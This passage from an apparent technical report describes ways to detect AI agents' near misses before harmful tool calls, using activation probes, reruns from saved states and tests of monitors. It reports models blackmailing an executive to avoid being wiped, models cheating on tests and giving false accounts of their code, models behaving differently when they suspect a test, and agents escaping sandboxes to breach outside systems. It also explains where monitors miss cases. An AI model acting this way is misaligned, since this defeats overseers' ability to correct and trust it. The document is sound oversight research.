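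Han and colleagues checked that the final-answer probe could work at all by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal at one tenth of full strength. The probe can therefore read an answer in some form, but the model could still represent its own answer in a form that this probe can't read.

Their follow-up is a counterexample. They tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, on multiple-choice exam questions. This time the probe read the whole reasoning up to each point. Its accuracy for the final answer was 62.8 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 23.0 points for the next option mentioned. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was 40.2 points above the baseline. When the model answered wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it wasn't just solving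 the question from the text.

The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so nobody knows which change reversed the result. A matched comparison failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. The result may have reversed because exam questions, like the anachronisms, are often easy enough to settle early, while the puzzles have to be worked out. The final-answer probe was at chance at the end of the puzzle prompt, before any reasoning.

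Han and colleagues also tested whether the signal for the next candidate affects the final answer. Steering could not settle this, because it changed none of 400 answers even when applied just before the model wrote them. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate with activations saved before another. The next candidate changed accordingly in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, against 0.3 per cent with no replacement. If the same holds for agents, a strong signal that the word "delete" is coming would be little help in predicting whether the agent will call the deletion tool.

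The objection is weaker for probes read before the reasoning, where the next word is seldom the name of an action. It applies more to the near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning, because the call or answer follows almost at once. Mendi and Bent similarly warn that the activations at that point may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. An operator who wants to use a probe during the reasoning should train a second probe to predict the next action mentioned, and check that the first still predicts the agent's behaviour when their predictions differ.

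### From any tool to a particular call

Most of these probes distinguish only two outcomes, such as calling a tool or not calling one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* studied that choice in Qwen3-8B without reasoning, using pairs of prompts that differed in a single verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" one. The average difference in activations gave a direction that also changed the model's decisions in long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7 per cent of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced a call at 70.0 per cent of the points where the model would have replied in text. With a random direction, these figures were 1.5 and 0.0 per cent.

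The same work found that the prompt's instructions for formatting tool calls create a strong default towards calling a tool, and that verbs like "discuss" suppress this default. This is fairly close to the everyday idea of a rejected action, since the agent tended towards a call and something in the request overrode that tendency. But the direction covers tool calls in general, so it would not distinguish an agent that lists files from one that deletes a snapshot.

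Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a model chooses. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then compared new requests with these averages. Shifting a model's activations from one tool's average towards another's made it call the second tool in 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs, across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

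As the push gradually increased, the activations moved smoothly from one tool towards the other, but the call switched at a single point. A model could therefore be very close to that point without any sign of it in its output, and a near-miss record should capture such cases. Requests that were about equally close to two tools were also more likely to lead to a wrong call. This signal identified wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models, which is useful but far from reliable.

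Steering failed when tools were similar. It never switched the model between a tool for sending emails and one for sending messages, or between tools from the same domain in a set of real APIs. A probe might therefore struggle to distinguish deleting an installation file from deleting a snapshot, even though only the second would be harmful. A text encoder that read the request, with no access to the model's activations, also identified the right tool about as well as the activations did.

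Wu and colleagues also tried to steer the value of an argument, and failed. That doesn't rule out reading the value with a probe, but a tool call's arguments come after its name, so the model may not have selected a value at the point where the probe reads the activations.

### What a probe could log

A realistic entry for the disk-space agent would be "before the reasoning, the probe gave a 0.3 probability of a call to the deletion tool, and the agent didn't make one". This records a tendency towards a kind of action, but it doesn't identify the snapshot as the target or explain why the agent decided not to delete it. If the operator trained no probe for changing permissions, the log would contain no entry for a tendency to do that.

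The probe's probabilities also need to be checked for calibration. Training counts a run as an error when the probe predicts a deletion and none follows, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a false alarm. A probe with a perfect AUROC would rank every run with a deletion above every run without one, but it could still give a score of 0.3 to runs that almost never end in deletion, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. A score of 0.3 measures closeness only if about 30 per cent of the situations that receive it end in a deletion. The operator can check this by rerunning the agent from a sample of those points.

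Training the probe requires examples of the harmful action, which should be rare in real use. The operator would probably have to create them in a simulated environment, and the probe might not work outside it. The performance of Mendi and Bent's probe fell to near chance when they moved it from short reconstructed conversations to complete ones. The tool-call direction did carry over from coding prompts to customer-service runs, so transfer is possible, but an operator would have to test each probe for it.

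Customers of a closed model can't see its activations, so the provider would have to run the probe and return only the score. Customers would then have to trust the provider's account of how it trained and tested the probe.

The evidence also comes from small models. The studies that disagree about whether decisions form early or late used models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues steered models of up to 27 billion, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* probed models of up to 70 billion. None of these studies trained a probe to predict harmful tool calls.

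## Rerunning the agent from the same point

Resampling directly estimates how close an agent came to a harmful call. It can reveal a danger the agent never wrote about, and unlike a probe, it doesn't require access to activations. But it takes a lot of computing time, and the result is only valid if each rerun matches the original situation.

### From a saved run to a percentage

Suppose the operator wants to know how close the disk-space agent came to deleting the snapshot.

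1. Save the exact context the model had read, the model version and the sampling settings. Save the environment too, including files, running programs and the state of each tool.
2. Choose a starting point, such as just before the reasoning that precedes the first tool call.
3. Restore the saved state in a sandbox, an isolated copy where calls can't affect real systems, and let the agent continue. Do this n times with fresh randomness.
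4. Classify the next tool call in each continuation as "deletes the snapshot" or "anything else".
5. Divide the number of deletions, k, by the number of reruns:

p̂ = k / n

*ProbGuard* (2026) uses the same estimate for unsafe text. It continues a partly written answer N times and calculates the share of finished answers that a judge rates unsafe.

If only the next call matters, the software can stop each rerun as soon as the model issues that call, without executing anything. This takes fairly little compute. But an agent could list files first and delete the snapshot three calls later. Counting those later deletions requires an environment that responds realistically and a rule for how long to follow each rerun.

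Classification errors matter more when the action is rare. If a judge wrongly labels 1 in 100 harmless calls as a deletion, it adds about one false deletion to the count per 100 reruns. Matching on the tool's name and the snapshot's identifier avoids most such errors, but an agent with a general shell tool can delete the same snapshot in many ways.

### Three deletions in a hundred

Say the agent deletes the snapshot in 3 of 100 reruns. The estimate is 3 per cent, but another 100 reruns could easily produce one deletion or six. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates:

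(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. With p̂ = 0.03 and n = 100, the middle of the interval is 4.7 per cent and the margin is 3.7 points, so the interval runs from about 1.0 to 8.5 per cent. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives an interval from −0.3 to 6.3 per cent, which includes negative rates that are impossible.

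If the operator defines a near miss as a deletion rate of at least 10 per cent, this case probably isn't one, because the whole interval is below 10 per cent. Eight deletions in 100 reruns would be inconclusive, because the interval would be about 4 to 15 per cent, which includes 10.

Finding no deletions doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

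p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 reruns this is 2.95 per cent. An agent that deletes the snapshot in about 3 per cent of runs would still complete 100 reruns without a deletion about one time in twenty.

These calculations assume that the reruns are independent. If the sandbox reuses a random seed or returns a cached answer from the model, 100 reruns may provide much less information than 100 independent ones would.

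### Before the reasoning and after it

The starting point can completely change the result. This table shows made-up results for the disk-space agent, using the reasoning passage earlier in the report.

| Last text before the reruns start | Reruns that delete the snapshot next |
|---|---|
| The user's request, with no reasoning yet | 3 of 100 |
| "deleting it would fix the problem in one step" | 14 of 100 |
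| "nobody has approved deleting it" | 1 of 100 |
| "I'll list the large files first" | 0 of 100 |

The first row estimates how often the agent deletes the snapshot when given this request. The other rows estimate how often it does so after it has written a particular piece of text. In this example, the agent's reasoning first made the deletion more likely, then less likely. An operator would miss the 14 per cent rate by rerunning the agent only from the beginning, and would find no danger by rerunning it only from the end.

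*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a model decided whether to interview a job applicant. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it answered no 99 per cent of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. "I'll list the large files first" probably has little effect for the same reason.

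In the notation used earlier, reruns from before the reasoning estimate P(a | h), and reruns from after it estimate P(a | h, u). P(a | h) is the average of P(a | h, u) over all the reasoning the model might write. A rate of 3 per cent could mean that every line of reasoning leaves a 3 per cent chance of deletion. It could also mean that 5 per cent of them lead to deletion 60 per cent of the time and the rest never do. In that case, the operator could look for what those few have in common.

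An operator who tries many starting points should decide in advance which one's rate to use. With 50 points and 100 reruns from each, the highest observed rate will usually be higher than the true rate for that point, partly because chance helped make it the highest.

### Using token probabilities instead

If the rerun starts after the agent's reasoning, the operator may not need to sample. When the model's software exposes token probabilities, the operator can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a call to get the probability of that call. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.04 to the deletion tool's name and then 0.75 to the snapshot's identifier, the probability of this exact call is 0.03.

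The probability of the first token alone can be a poor guide to the probability of a tool call. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that tokens rarely correspond one-to-one with actions, since "move left" and "move right" start with the same token. "delete_snapshot" and "delete_file" might also share their first token, though only one of the calls is dangerous. An action can also be written in several ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of each. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's possible outputs as a branching tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. Because it may miss some, the sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful output.

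If the rerun starts before the reasoning, the operator can combine the two methods by sampling the reasoning 100 times, calculating the probability of the deletion after each sample, and averaging the results. This is more precise than counting deletions if the reasoning often leaves the choice open. If the reasoning nearly always settles the choice, each probability will be close to 0 or 1, and the average will be hardly more precise than a count.

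The calculation has to use the agent's sampling settings. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability such as 95 per cent. A deletion token with a raw probability of 3 per cent could fall outside that set, and the agent would then never select it at that point.

### What it costs to find a rare action

The chance of seeing an action at least once in n reruns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach 95 per cent, the operator needs

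n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Estimating the rate takes many more reruns than seeing the action once does. The standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing the 95 per cent margin of error to a fifth of the rate takes about 96(1 − p)/p reruns.

| True rate | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the action | Reruns to estimate the rate to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 860 |
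| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 960,000 |

Rates as low as 0.01 per cent still matter, because an agent that faces the same situation 10,000 times a day would take the action about once a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling on five open models, using 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but over 10,000 samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

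They reduce the cost with importance sampling. The idea is to steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and correct for the steering afterwards. If P(x) is the original model's probability of producing text x and Q(x) is the steered copy's, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful text and 0 otherwise. Suppose a steered copy of the disk-space agent deletes the snapshot in 60 of 100 reruns, and that it was 20 times as likely as the original to produce each of those texts. Each deletion then counts as one twentieth, and the estimate is 3 per cent.

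In their tests, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The tests covered text answers. Agents would be harder because the correction multiplies a ratio for every token between the starting point and the call, so after long reasoning a few reruns could dominate the estimate. The steering also requires access to the model's activations.

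### Which sentences lead to the action

Resampling can also show which parts of the reasoning make an action more likely. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model handles email for a fictional company. The model learns that the chief technology officer plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

The researchers collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, the largest with hundreds of billions of parameters. They then ran 100 continuations for every sentence in each text. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. (A near-miss investigation would use the same method in the opposite direction, starting from harmless runs and looking for points where harm becomes likely.)

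To measure a sentence's importance, they removed it, let the model write something different in its place, and compared the outcomes:

importance = D_KL(outcomes with a different sentence ‖ outcomes with the original sentence)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With only two possible outcomes and natural logarithms, a change in the blackmail rate from 54 to 50 per cent gives a value of roughly 0.003.

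At first, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important, partly because a model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later. The researchers therefore also measured resilience, the number of times they had to remove an idea before it stopped coming back. Each time it returned, they resampled from the point where it reappeared. A second version of the importance measure used only reruns in which the idea never came back.

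Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four removals, the fewest of any category. Their importance on the second measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that laid out a plan mattered more. The researchers conclude that these survival statements look more like justifications after the fact than causes of the blackmail.

They present this as a null result that doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the context, so the motive could still influence the model without appearing in its text. Reruns in which an idea never returns may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to that idea. For the disk-space agent, removing "nobody has approved deleting it" would test the effect of that sentence, not the effect of the missing approval.

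Another experiment moved reasoning from one context to another. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and 100 times without it. The researchers chose 40 questions where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it.

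They cut each text off after every sentence in turn, put the first part into a prompt without the hint, and ran 100 continuations. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they transplanted more of the text. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The model also wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30 per cent less often when it had seen the hint.

This is a problem for near-miss records that try to identify a single decision point. An agent might move towards a deletion over 30 sentences that each seem harmless. Reruns from several places in the text could detect the gradual shift, but a search for one revealing sentence would not.

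Rerunning a 50-sentence text 100 times from each sentence would take 5,000 continuations, and Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. In the job-applicant experiments, they instead generated 500 reasoning texts per prompt and reran only once from each sentence. One rerun gives almost no information about an individual sentence, but grouping similar sentences showed which kinds of statement changed the decision.

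### What breaks a rerun

A rerun is informative only if the agent faces the same situation as in the original run. Suppose the owner approves deleting the snapshot a day after the recorded run. If the agent reads the live approval list during a rerun, it may delete the snapshot because the deletion is now approved.

Rerunning an agent from the same point requires restoring files and running programs as well as the conversation, because the agent's actions change them too. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agent sandboxes, keeps files and program memory together as one state. Restoring only the files may leave a program's memory referring to a file that no longer exists. *DeltaBox* is also meant to start many sandboxes from one saved state, which resampling requires.

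The operator cannot undo some effects, such as a sent email. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents issue different tool calls after a restore, and that software designed to catch duplicate requests can miss them as a result. A rerun connected to a real payment service might therefore pay the same bill twice. Reruns can also affect one another. If the first of 100 reruns deletes a real snapshot, the other 99 start without it.

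Replacing live services with recorded answers solves only part of this. The recording contains answers only to the calls the agent originally made, and a rerun may make different ones. The operator then needs a simulated service, and the estimated rate depends partly on how realistic it is. If a service's results change from day to day, the operator also has to choose whether to hold them fixed, which estimates the risk in the recorded situation, or let them vary, which estimates the risk across similar situations.

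A new system prompt, or even a different date in the context, could mean that the rerun no longer tests the original decision. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The model must also be the same version. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, derive a limit on how much a changed model can affect the outcome. If two versions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any set of actions, then over L decisions the rate of an outcome can differ by at most

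1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ

If two versions of a model differ by one percentage point per decision, their deletion rates could differ by up to 9.6 points over ten decisions. The real difference would often be much smaller, but an update could still hide or create a 3 per cent deletion rate. If the provider has retired the old version, the operator can only estimate what its replacement would do.

The effect of editing an agent's reasoning can depend on whether the model generated the new text. To test whether doubt would have stopped the blackmail, a researcher could insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" by hand, or sample many possible next sentences from the model and keep one that expresses doubt. Macar and colleagues compared these methods and found that handwritten sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, while sentences the model had generated at that point sometimes reduced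 it by as much as 100 per cent. The model continued as if the inserted sentence were not there after 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4 per cent of its own.

This makes it harder to interpret tests that deliberately damage the reasoning, like the one by Ye and colleagues described earlier. If the answer doesn't change, the reasoning may have been unimportant, or the model may have ignored a sentence it would never have written.

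### Checking that the restored state is the same

Meng and colleagues use replay to train agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. At a saved decision point, the software restores two copies of the tools, runs the agent's chosen action in one and an alternative in the other, and has the same version of the model finish both runs. The difference in final score is a noisy measure of how much better the chosen action was than the alternative. An operator could force the snapshot deletion in a sandbox in the same way. That would show how much damage the deletion would have done, but not how likely the agent was to choose it.

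Their saved state includes information the agent never sees, such as internal counters, the identity of the search index and the state of the random number generators. To test the restoration, they compared every listed field and the result the tools returned after an identical next action. They found no mismatches in 20,480 restorations on one set of questions and 19,456 on another. By the formula for zero observed events, the true mismatch rates are probably below about 0.015 per cent. The test covered only the fields they listed, in a local search service with fixed documents. They note that live services and irreversible actions would need isolation or an accurate simulator.

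Robotics researchers have run similar checks in simulation. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots at regular intervals and ran 128,340 branches from those points to find out whether a failing robot could still recover. The robot's joints followed the recorded path exactly in all 3,000 test replays. But a stricter test, using cases where the correct result was known, revealed a mismatch in the robot's observations when there was sensor noise. The researchers corrected the software and reran the affected cases. For the disk-space agent, an equivalent mismatch would be a sandbox with the right files but a listing tool that shows them differently.

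The measured rate depends on how much randomness the reruns include. One robot controller in the same experiments was deterministic, so without added noise it repeated its original failure. With small random disturbances to its movements, 14 of 66 failed runs had at least one saved point from which simply continuing met the researchers' standard for recovery. Similarly, an agent that always picks its most likely token will usually repeat the recorded run, so reruns at that setting can't estimate how often an agent with normal randomness would delete the snapshot.

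Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also saved effort by starting with 4 branches per point and increasing to 16 where the result was close to their threshold. When they checked this method against 32 branches at every point, the verdict differed in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. The method worked because their main threshold was a 50 per cent chance of success. But if an agent takes an action 3 per cent of the time, even 32 reruns would miss it about 38 per cent of the time.

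### What the agent might have done

Even perfect reruns show only what the agent might have done, not what it considered in the recorded run. If 3 of 100 reruns delete the snapshot, each deletion follows from newly generated text. One of those texts might contain the sentence "last week's backup is already out of date", which shows the operator one way this agent can arrive at a deletion but isn't evidence that the same thought played any part in the original run.

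Reruns that start partway through the recorded reasoning are closer to the original, because they share its text up to that point. If 14 per cent of these reruns delete the snapshot, then the agent had reached a state from which it sometimes does so. But we can't tell from this rate whether the model already represented the deletion as an option at that point or would only have arrived at it two sentences later.

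The same limit applies when developers rerun an agent after an incident. *Začíná se umělá inteligence bouřit?* (2026), on the Czech news site volny.centrum.cz, reports that OpenAI plans to do this following its October 2026 incidents. Reruns can show whether the behaviour is common and which changes make it rarer. In a near-miss record, the operator should therefore write that the agent deleted the snapshot in 3 of 100 reruns, and state the point from which they began. The operator needs evidence from the recorded run to claim that the agent considered the deletion in that run.

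## Testing whether a near-miss record is reliable

A finished run doesn't show whether the agent almost made a particular tool call, such as a deletion. This makes a near-miss record harder to check than a spam filter, whose developer can read an email and see whether it was spam. A test of the record therefore needs to state what the record should capture and include some cases where the tester knows the right answer in advance.

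### Choosing a target that someone can check

The different kinds of record make different claims, and each claim needs its own kind of check.

| Claim about the disk-space agent | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| It issued the deletion and a guard stopped it | The guard's own log |
| Its reasoning weighed the deletion | People reading the reasoning |
| It was likely to delete the snapshot | Reruns from a stated point |
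| It represented the deletion internally but never wrote about it | Only artificial cases, where researchers alter the activations themselves |

If the operator checks an extraction program against reruns, the program may score poorly only because the agent writes about deletions it would almost never carry out.

### Planted temptations and harmless twins

A planted temptation is a situation, built by the tester, in which a harmful shortcut would solve the agent's problem. For example, a sandbox could have a full disk with one large snapshot that holds the only copy of some records. The tester then knows which call would be harmful and that the agent had the chance to make it.

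This doesn't guarantee a near miss, because a careful agent may never come close to deleting the snapshot. The tester can rerun each case 100 times and count it as a real near miss if the agent deletes the snapshot in at least 10 reruns. The tester should exclude cases where the sampling interval for the deletion rate includes 10%. The tester then measures the record's recall on the real near misses, using only runs in which the agent didn't delete the snapshot.

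A matched harmless task measures false alarms. It uses the same full disk and snapshot, but the owner has approved the deletion and a second copy exists, so any flag for an unauthorised deletion is a false alarm. An unrelated easy task, such as fixing a spelling mistake, would be a weaker control. A program that reacts to the word "snapshot" would raise no alarms on the spelling task, but it would flag both versions of the disk task.

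To test a program that reads an agent's reasoning, testers can also take passages from real runs and add either a sentence that weighs the deletion and rejects it or one that only quotes the company's rule about backups. It doesn't matter whether the agent would have written those sentences, because only the program is being tested. But handwritten sentences are probably clearer than real ones, so the measured recall may be too high.

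Planted temptations test an agent reliably only if it treats them like real ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks with planted chances to cheat. The model cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on average and almost never in most environments, while the next best model, Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30 per cent. But Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental flaws in the scoring of a coding task that peralice tried next. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively concluded that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a near-miss test that used only planted temptations could make Fable 5.2 look much safer than it is.

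### Labels from people who can't see the flags

Human labels are the natural reference for checking claims about written reasoning. The labellers shouldn't see the record's flags or know how the run ended, because a passing remark about a snapshot looks more serious to someone who knows the agent deleted it an hour later.

At least two people should label each passage independently. Their raw agreement can be misleading when near misses are rare. If two labellers each mark a random 5 per cent of passages, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of them, almost always because both marked nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

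κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these labellers actually agree on 96 per cent of passages, κ is (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58. That is only moderate agreement, and the written rule for what counts as weighing an action probably needs revising.

Labellers need the execution log, the files, and enough time to compare them with the agent's account. When peralice skimmed runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader look faulty. A closer look showed that the model had given false numbers for what its code did.

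### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and 500 of them are near misses. A record with 80 per cent recall flags 400 of these. If it also flags 2 per cent of the other 99,500 decisions, it adds 1,990 false alarms. Its precision is then 400 / 2,390, or about 17 per cent, so a reviewer has to read about six flags to find one near miss.

The same record would look excellent in a test with 500 real near misses and 500 harmless decisions. It would raise only 10 false alarms there, for a precision of about 98 per cent. Test results should therefore give recall and the false-positive rate separately, along with the share of real cases expected in actual use. With π for that share, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate,

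precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The record would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4 per cent to reach 50 per cent precision in this example. Showing that the rate is below that would take about 750 harmless cases with no false alarms, by the formula for zero observed events.

The record's recall could halve, perhaps because an update makes the agent write shorter reasoning, while the agent still comes close to harm as often as before.

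| | 80% recall | 40% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real near misses flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Real near misses missed | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 17% | 9% |

An operator who counts confirmed near misses would see them fall by half and might conclude that the update made the agent safer. The total number of flags would fall by only 8 per cent, which an operator might not notice.

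Someone who knows the record's error rates can correct the total:

estimated share of near misses = (share of decisions flagged − f) / (r − f)

With the original numbers this gives (0.0239 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), or 0.5 per cent, which is correct. But the correction is very sensitive to errors in the measured false-positive rate. If the tester measured that rate as 1.7 per cent instead of 2, the estimate would rise from 500 near misses to about 880. At 2.3 per cent it would fall to about 120, and at 2.4 per cent it would be negative. For rare events, it is usually better to have people check the flags and to measure recall regularly with known cases. Without these checks, a detector that raises too many alarms can still produce a plausible total, as the comparison of four detectors on the airline benchmark showed.

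### Estimating the cases that everyone missed

Two reviewers can give a rough idea of how many cases both of them missed. Suppose they read the same runs independently. One finds 60 near misses and the other finds 40, with 24 on both lists. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 40, or 60 per cent. If that reviewer finds 60 per cent of all near misses, then the 60 on their list imply a total of about 100:

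N ≈ 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

Together they found 76 different cases, so about 24 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that a case found by one reviewer is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both will find the obvious ones. Suppose the runs contain another 50 near misses, worded so vaguely that neither reviewer recognises them. The lists would still have 60 and 40 entries with 24 in common, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number is 150. Judge models from the same family may miss the same cases, which may also be one reason why one monitor's misses rose from 19 to 51 per cent when it could read the full reasoning.

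False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If each reviewer adds 20 false cases that the other doesn't, the lists grow to 80 and 60 while the overlap stays at 24, and the formula gives 200 instead of 100. People need to remove false alarms before calculating the overlap.

The overlap between the two reviewers' findings can't be used to count near misses that left no text, because neither reviewer could have found them. To look for those, the operator can pick decision points at random, whether or not the record flagged them, and rerun the agent from each. This takes a lot of computation. At the rate in the example, 1,000 random points would include only about five real near misses, and rerunning the agent 100 times from each point would mean 100,000 reruns.

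OpenAI uses a less intensive form of random checking in the internal system that monitors its agents. Activation probes screen some of the activity first, and a reviewer model then examines what they flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of what the probes didn't flag because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that training runs of frontier models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the random sample doesn't include them.

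If the reviewer found three genuine cases in a 5 per cent sample, the best estimate for all the unflagged activity would be 60, but with so few cases, anything from about 12 to 175 would be plausible. These estimates exclude any cases that the reviewer also missed.

### Replaying the July 2026 incident

Past incidents are another source of known cases. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began when OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations, but it later expanded its monitoring and ran the recorded activity through the new system.

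In this replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, Business Today reports. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its responders time to stop the agents before they reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's August technical report had already claimed that its production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe.

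The replay shows that the monitors can detect this particular sequence of events early enough to be useful. A miss would have revealed an obvious gap, but one success is weak evidence about recall in general, because even a monitor that catches only 5 per cent of incidents would catch a single randomly chosen one 5 per cent of the time. This incident also wasn't chosen at random; it was the reason OpenAI expanded the monitoring. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

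The alert time should also be reported with a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised false alarms at random, averaging one an hour, would have a 39 per cent chance of raising at least one in any given half hour. Replaying several weeks of ordinary activity through the same system would measure its false-alarm rate and show how informative an alert after 30 minutes is. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters makes a related objection to monitoring written reasoning, that detecting a problem in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. Replaying a recording can't test whether responders would have acted on the alert in time.

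A live case from September gives somewhat better evidence, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. A model in training used a misconfigured DNS service, part of the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the case is public because the monitors caught it, so it doesn't show how many others they missed.

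In both cases the monitors reacted to actions the agents had already taken. An operator would test a near-miss record on the July incident by cutting the recording off before the escape and checking whether the record flags the agents' approach to it. The test should also include similar stretches from runs that ended without trouble. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a programme broader than one replay, which includes simulated attacks, audits of current internal activity and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system.

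### When the agent suspects a test

Even when a record's recall is known, its near-miss rates may apply only to the test, most simply because tests give the agent more opportunities for near misses than real work does. A planted temptation appears in every test run, but perhaps only one real task in a thousand involves an irreplaceable snapshot. If the agent behaved identically in both, 10 near misses per 100 test runs would then correspond to about one per 10,000 real tasks. Operators should report the rate per opportunity and separately estimate how often opportunities arise.

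The agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable decisions from real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. The models wrote that they suspected an evaluation far more often in the test (57.0 to 83.7 per cent of attempts) than in real use (4.6 to 23.5 per cent).

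All six suspicious models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The purpose that the models attributed to the test mattered more. They succeeded in 46.1 per cent of attempts overall, but in 61.3 per cent of those where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their data, they succeeded in 22.8 per cent.

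That difference could have come from the kinds of tasks on which models guessed wrong, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an intervention. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

The disk-space agent could make the same mistake. If it finds a file saying "do not delete this snapshot" and thinks a tester planted the file as an attack, it may ignore the warning and move closer to the deletion. In real use it would probably assume a colleague wrote the file and obey it. The test would then show more near misses than real use. An agent that guessed the test's true purpose could be unusually careful, and the test would show fewer.

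These results come from six models, and the test cases only approximately match real ones. The percentages count only suspicion that the models wrote down, so the true share could be higher. Exame points out that this written suspicion doesn't prove the models deliberately hid anything. OpenAI has warned elsewhere that a model's written reasoning about tests and oversight may not stay readable as training continues. An operator therefore can't fix the problem by discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test.

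Using real conversations makes a test more realistic, but the model may still notice if a simulated tool gives an answer that doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. OpenAI warns in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next.

### Comparing one model version with the next

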